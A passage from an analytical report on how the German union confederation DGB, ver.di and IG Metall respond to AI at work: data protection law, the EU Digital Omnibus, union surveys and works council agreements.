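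Bitkom also saw no reason for special information rights on AI systems outside the high-risk class, and wanted the AI Act to take precedence. The government no longer wanted collective agreements to serve as a legal basis for processing employee data. Bitkom wanted to keep this option, which the DGB's own draft had also provided for.

The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, about a month after the draft appeared, and the draft never became law. Business groups still campaign against a new attempt. The Bavarian business association vbw says a separate act is unnecessary because existing law protects employees well enough. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Verhinderung eines eigenständigen Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes* (2024), was still current in May 2026 and lists statements sent to ministries and members of parliament the previous year. In Bitkom's *Wirtschaft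 will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), nine in ten companies call for reform of the GDPR and its supervision, and half say data protection hinders their use of AI. These are self-assessments, but they help explain why the unions now have to defend existing rules as well as ask for new ones.

### Employee data in the Omnibus

The second part of the Digital Omnibus, still a proposal in November 2026, would change the GDPR. The DGB and its member unions oppose most of the changes that would affect employees.

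The most technical dispute concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. Under the Commission's proposal, such data would not count as personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient could do so. If the call centre sent its vendor the ratings under code numbers and kept the list of names, the vendor might be able to treat the ratings as non-personal data and pass them to a firm that can work out who the agents are. The DGB accepts that the EU's Court of Justice decides such questions case by case, but cites a September 2025 ruling under which the data remain personal if third parties may be able to match them to someone.

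The Commission also wants to make it easier to train and run AI with personal data. The DGB reads the proposal as creating a legal presumption that a company has a legitimate interest in doing so. It considers this unnecessary because the court already accepts that commercial interests can be legitimate. It is more worried about a new exception to the general ban on processing sensitive data, which includes data on health and trade union membership. In its view, the development of AI cannot justify such an exception.

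Two other changes would affect disputes between employees and employers. Companies could leave a decision required by a contract entirely to software, even if a person could make it. They could also refuse a request for access to personal data, or charge for it, if the person was misusing the right for purposes other than data protection. An agent who has lost her job may well request her ratings to challenge the dismissal. The DGB notes that under the court's case law she does not need a data protection motive, and fears that employees without access could not enforce their other rights.

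Turki (2026), in *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein*, reports that a study by the European Trade Union Institute also concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. The institute is close to the unions, so its conclusion is unsurprising. But the Commission made the proposal without first carrying out a comprehensive impact assessment of its own.

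## Where ver.di and IG Metall put the weight

ver.di and IG Metall support the DGB's common demands, but each also publishes surveys, guides and statements of its own. In these, IG Metall writes more about competitive firms and about agreements that works councils can negotiate now. ver.di writes more about employees' lack of influence and about who controls the technology. The gap is narrower than it looks, partly because the two unions asked different people different questions.

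### Two surveys from 2025

In 2025 IG Metall surveyed works councils about their firms' economic situation and included questions on AI. ver.di surveyed employees in information and communications technology (ICT). The DGB summarised both surveys in a special issue of its newsletter on AI.

| | IG Metall | ver.di |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Works councils from 2,600 firms | More than 13,000 employees |
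| Sectors | All those IG Metall organises | ICT only |
| Jobs | 20 percent saw job cuts because of AI, 4 percent saw new jobs | 45.4 percent saw a higher risk of losing their own job |
| Monitoring | 32 percent saw more outside control and surveillance | 52.6 percent experienced more monitoring of their work |
| The work itself | 73 percent saw AI make work easier | 65.8 percent faced higher demands on their knowledge and skills |

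Only 27 percent of firms in IG Metall's sectors use AI, so the 73 percent of works councils that say AI has made work easier can't be a share of all those surveyed. The figures on effects almost certainly cover only the firms with AI, which would be about 700 of the 2,600. Job cuts in one in five of those would be cuts in about 140 firms, or roughly one in twenty of all the firms surveyed. The DGB's wording, that works councils see job cuts in every fifth firm, makes the cuts sound more widespread than that.

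On the other hand, 75 percent of firms with 3,000 or more employees use AI, so a small share of firms may account for many workers. The survey also counts firms rather than jobs, so a firm that cuts five posts counts the same as one that creates two hundred. IG Metall itself warns that the results do not show whether AI leads to more or fewer jobs overall.

ver.di's respondents answered for themselves. Nearly half, 48.6 percent, said they often or very often felt at the mercy of AI and digital technology, and only 5 percent had substantial influence on how AI was introduced at their workplace. The second figure need not mean that codetermination has failed. A call centre agent may have no personal say over the rating software while her works council has negotiated strict limits on it. It is still awkward for the unions, because the survey included staff of Deutsche Telekom, one of the employers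 whose AI procedures the DGB holds up as a model. The 5 percent covers the whole sector, and Telekom may do better.

Other answers were more hopeful. Of the respondents, 70.9 percent felt well qualified for the demands of AI, and 66.4 percent of the Telekom employees had taken relevant training in the previous year. But if the same people were asked about their qualifications and their job security, at least 16 percent must have felt both well qualified and more likely to lose their job, since the shares for those two answers add up to more than 100 percent. Both unions ask for more training, although training evidently does not make everyone feel secure in their job.

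The figures in the table measure different things, so they don't show that AI threatens jobs twice as often in services as in industry. A works council that reports job cuts is describing the past, while an employee who sees a higher risk is judging the future, and both answers could be true of the same firm. Answers about monitoring can differ too. If one department out of thirty gets new software, the works council can report more surveillance while most of the firm's employees truthfully report no change.

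ver.di's figures come from ICT, which is probably the part of its membership that uses AI most. The federal institute's 2024 survey of employees, which the DGB summarises in the same issue, found very high use of AI in IT and scientific services, much lower use in logistics, and less in the public service than in private firms. Across the whole economy, the survey found that the share of employees using AI differed by only a few percentage points between services and manufacturing.

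IG Metall's own results make the contrast between office and factory look even weaker. In the firms that use AI, the most common application is writing text (64 percent), followed by administrative processes (52 percent) and chatbots (51 percent). Engineering is at 34 percent and quality assurance, which would include the factory's inspection cameras, is at 33 percent. Production planning (15 percent) and predictive maintenance (13 percent) are less common. DGB NRW (2026), the confederation's district in North Rhine-Westphalia, wrote in a January statement for an inquiry into AI that intelligent robots could take over heavy physical work in the metal industry. That may well happen, but for now a works council in that industry is more likely to negotiate over a program that drafts letters, the same kind of program that ver.di's works councils deal with.

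### Competitiveness, jobs and European AI

Christiane Benner, who chairs IG Metall, states the union's aims most clearly in the foreword to its guide for works councils. She calls AI necessary to strengthen Germany as a business location and sees it as a basis for skilled work. She also says AI must not discriminate in hiring, restrict employees' freedom, increase the strain on them or be used to monitor their performance and conduct.

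IG Metall repeats the argument about competitiveness in its practical advice to works councils. The guide that Jonas Grasy of the IMU Institute wrote with the union's policy staff lists goals that a works council might want in the preamble to an agreement, including keeping the company competitive. After its 2025 survey, IG Metall also suggested that works councils examine how AI could help competitiveness, identify which groups of employees might lose by it, and make up for this with training. The union presumably reasons that a plant that falls behind its rivals will lose the jobs anyway.

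ver.di's chair, Frank Werneke, also has views on economic policy, but they concern independence. In an interview reported in Unternehmen-Heute's *Verdi-Chef will eigene europäische KI-Entwicklung* on 3 November 2026, Werneke called for Europe to develop its own AI, and for cloud services that neither the American nor the Chinese government can get into. This would matter to a city administration that keeps residents' files in a cloud. It would do little for employment in call centres, since a European chatbot can replace an agent as easily as an American one.

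Werneke was more pessimistic than Benner about jobs. ver.di sees AI steadily reducing employment at banks, insurers, telecommunications companies, call centres and IT firms. But Werneke added that many posts have to be refilled as the population ages, and that one can only speculate about the net effect. IG Metall had given a similar warning with its survey. Werneke also expected some benefit where AI takes over repetitive tasks and the remaining work becomes more demanding.

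Detlef Gerst, one of the IG Metall specialists who worked with Grasy on the guide, has been somewhat cautious about the larger forecasts. His presentation on AI and power includes a slide on whether technology will one day replace or dominate people. The slide cites the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who expected technology to change work fundamentally, and a 2018 newspaper article by Caspar Hirschi, who wrote that the ideas behind such forecasts were up to 250 years old and that the evidence for them had hardly improved. Hirschi wrote this four years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to present systems. IG Metall's survey, in which five times as many works councils saw job cuts as saw new jobs, is better evidence, though on a much narrower question.

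The two unions also phrase their demands on jobs differently. Werneke wants to prevent dismissals caused by AI. Grasy's suggested preamble would record that staff cuts, lower pay and lower skill levels are not aims of using AI. The preamble covers more, because an employer can also cut staff by not replacing people who retire. But it is weaker, because a preamble creates no direct duties, although labour courts consult it when the two sides dispute what a clause means. The factory's management could sign it in good faith, install the cameras to catch more faulty parts, and find afterwards that it needed four fewer inspectors. The guide therefore has separate chapters on protecting jobs and pay.

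A week after Werneke's interview, ver.di and Fraunhofer IAO published their joint position paper, with ten theses on how to design work with AI. They want to combine AI's potential for innovation with employees' interests, so ver.di too is telling companies that AI can be good for business. The institute has also worked with IG Metall. It published the 2021 volume by Hoppe and Hermes, which Hermes co-wrote for IG Metall.

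ver.di can look more hostile to AI than it is. At a 2026 conference for staff councils in Berlin, Müller gave the talk labelled "Contra" in a session on whether AI was a curse or a blessing. Müller's own title repeated the two options and then added "or" and three dots, apparently because neither would do. In the 2023 slide deck, Müller began the list of practical uses with the detection of tumours and the diagnosis of rare diseases. The same deck contained a demand that reaches far beyond the workplace, namely that gains from AI should help pay for social security. No works council can negotiate that with an employer.

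The same is true of copyright. ver.di organises people in the media, and AI companies train generative models on the kind of work they produce. A freelance journalist usually has no works council at the newspaper, let alone at the AI company, so codetermination doesn't help her here. She needs copyright law, or a contract that requires her consent and pays her. The DGB also commented on copyright when the AI Act was finished. In most of the firms that IG Metall organises, the practical question is who may use the content that AI generates. The model works agreement on AI from HUMAINE (2026), a publicly funded research centre in Bochum, has a copyright clause that covers this content, but the clause doesn't help people whose work was used to train the AI.

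### Agreements now, rights later

Most of IG Metall's guide consists of suggested wording for a framework agreement, with explanations. Many firms already have such an agreement for IT in general, which normally sets out what data a program may hold, who has access and which other systems it may connect to. Grasy considers these rules still necessary but often no longer sufficient. With conventional software, the same input gives the same result and a specialist can trace how the program reached it. An AI system forms its own rules in training, and these are difficult or impossible for people to understand. In the call centre, a list of permitted data fields would show that the software stores the length of each call, but not why it rates one agent as unfriendly.

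Grasy therefore recommends adding rules on AI to the existing IT agreement, either by revising it or by signing a supplement. The employer fills in a standard form for each system, and the two sides grade the system's risk and assess its consequences. Further chapters deal with pilot projects, training, employees' liability for mistakes, and a later review of how the technology has worked. An appendix covers the environment.

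A less obvious problem is which works council should sign. Companies with several sites often prefer one agreement with the central works council or, in a corporate group, the group works council. But under the Works Constitution Act, the local council is responsible unless the matter concerns several sites and the local councils cannot settle it themselves. Grasy warns that convenience alone does not make the higher council responsible. The local councils can delegate the matter upwards, with or without the power to decide, which makes a central agreement legally secure. Grasy also suggests checking separately whether training, health risks and environmental protection are better handled locally.

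Benner promises a model text in the foreword, but Grasy says a few pages later that the wording is not a model works agreement and that nobody should copy it unchecked. Grasy argues that an agreement has to suit the firm because it sets up a new way for the employer and the works council to work together. This is sound advice for a council with time and an expert, though one with five members and a deadline may prefer a template. HUMAINE's annotated template is on the website of the office that IG Metall runs with the Ruhr University in Bochum.

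IG Metall has also introduced AI among its own staff of about 2,500. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, employees first tried out the tools together in a protected setting, and the union then based binding agreements on what they had learned. Those agreements are meant to encourage more use of AI but rule it out in some cases. Testing tools before agreeing on rules can be compatible with the DGB's demand that codetermination begin before an employer buys a system, since the DGB also counts pilot projects with employee feedback among the methods that work. But the works council must still be able to reject a tool after the pilot, which gets harder once people have grown used to it.

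None of this helps a works council whose employer refuses to negotiate a framework agreement, which is the case ver.di starts from. The binding procedural right that Müller found missing from the 2021 reform would stop an employer from introducing a system without going through the process with the works council, though it would not determine the agreement's content.

The two approaches complement each other. A works council that won the procedural right would still need to know what to put in the agreement, and IG Metall's guide would help with that. Until the Bundestag changes the law, the guide is the more useful of the two for a council with a cooperative employer, but it is nearly useless for a council without one. The DGB's common concept draws on both approaches and would let works councils enforce framework agreements.

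Public administration is harder to cover because separate laws govern its staff councils. The form for describing a system, the risk grading and the chapter on training could all go into a service agreement with few changes, but Grasy's rules on who signs would not carry over. An example like Stuttgart's is therefore more useful to ver.di than a private company's agreement, however good. The public service still uses less AI than private firms do, so some staff councils have the advantage of being able to negotiate before AI tools are introduced.

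### Where their interests could collide

The DGB regularly brings the two unions together on AI. For a conference in Stuttgart on 6 July 2026, the DGB (2026) put Barbara Resch and Maike Schollenberger, who head IG Metall and ver.di in Baden-Württemberg, on a panel with a representative of the state's employers. The panel was about shaping a future with AI together.

Much of the difference in tone also comes from the audience. IG Metall wrote its guide for works councils that must reach an agreement with management, and it is natural for both sides to mention the company's success in the preamble. Werneke was speaking to newspaper readers about the labour market.

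Some conflicts of interest would remain even so. Suppose a car maker pays an outside call centre to answer its customers, then replaces most of that service with a chatbot. The car maker's works council, with its IG Metall members, may see lower costs and safer jobs at the plant. The call centre, whose staff ver.di would represent, loses the contract. Its works council has no say because another company made the decision. IG Metall's survey would not record the lost jobs either, because the works councils it covers report on their own firms. A framework agreement at the car maker could cover the effects on contractors, but the car maker's works council would have little reason to use its bargaining power for this.

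The rules for AI in machines could divide IG Metall's members. Some build machines for export, and their employers would save money if the AI Act imposed fewer requirements on manufacturers. Others work beside those machines and depend on the tests that manufacturers would then skip. The DGB has sided with the second group and rejects exemptions for whole industries. Benner's view that Germany needs AI does not imply support for lighter rules, and she calls in the same foreword for careful regulation of how firms introduce it. But if competitiveness is one of IG Metall's aims, the union will be more receptive than ver.di to a machine builder that blames the AI Act for lost orders.
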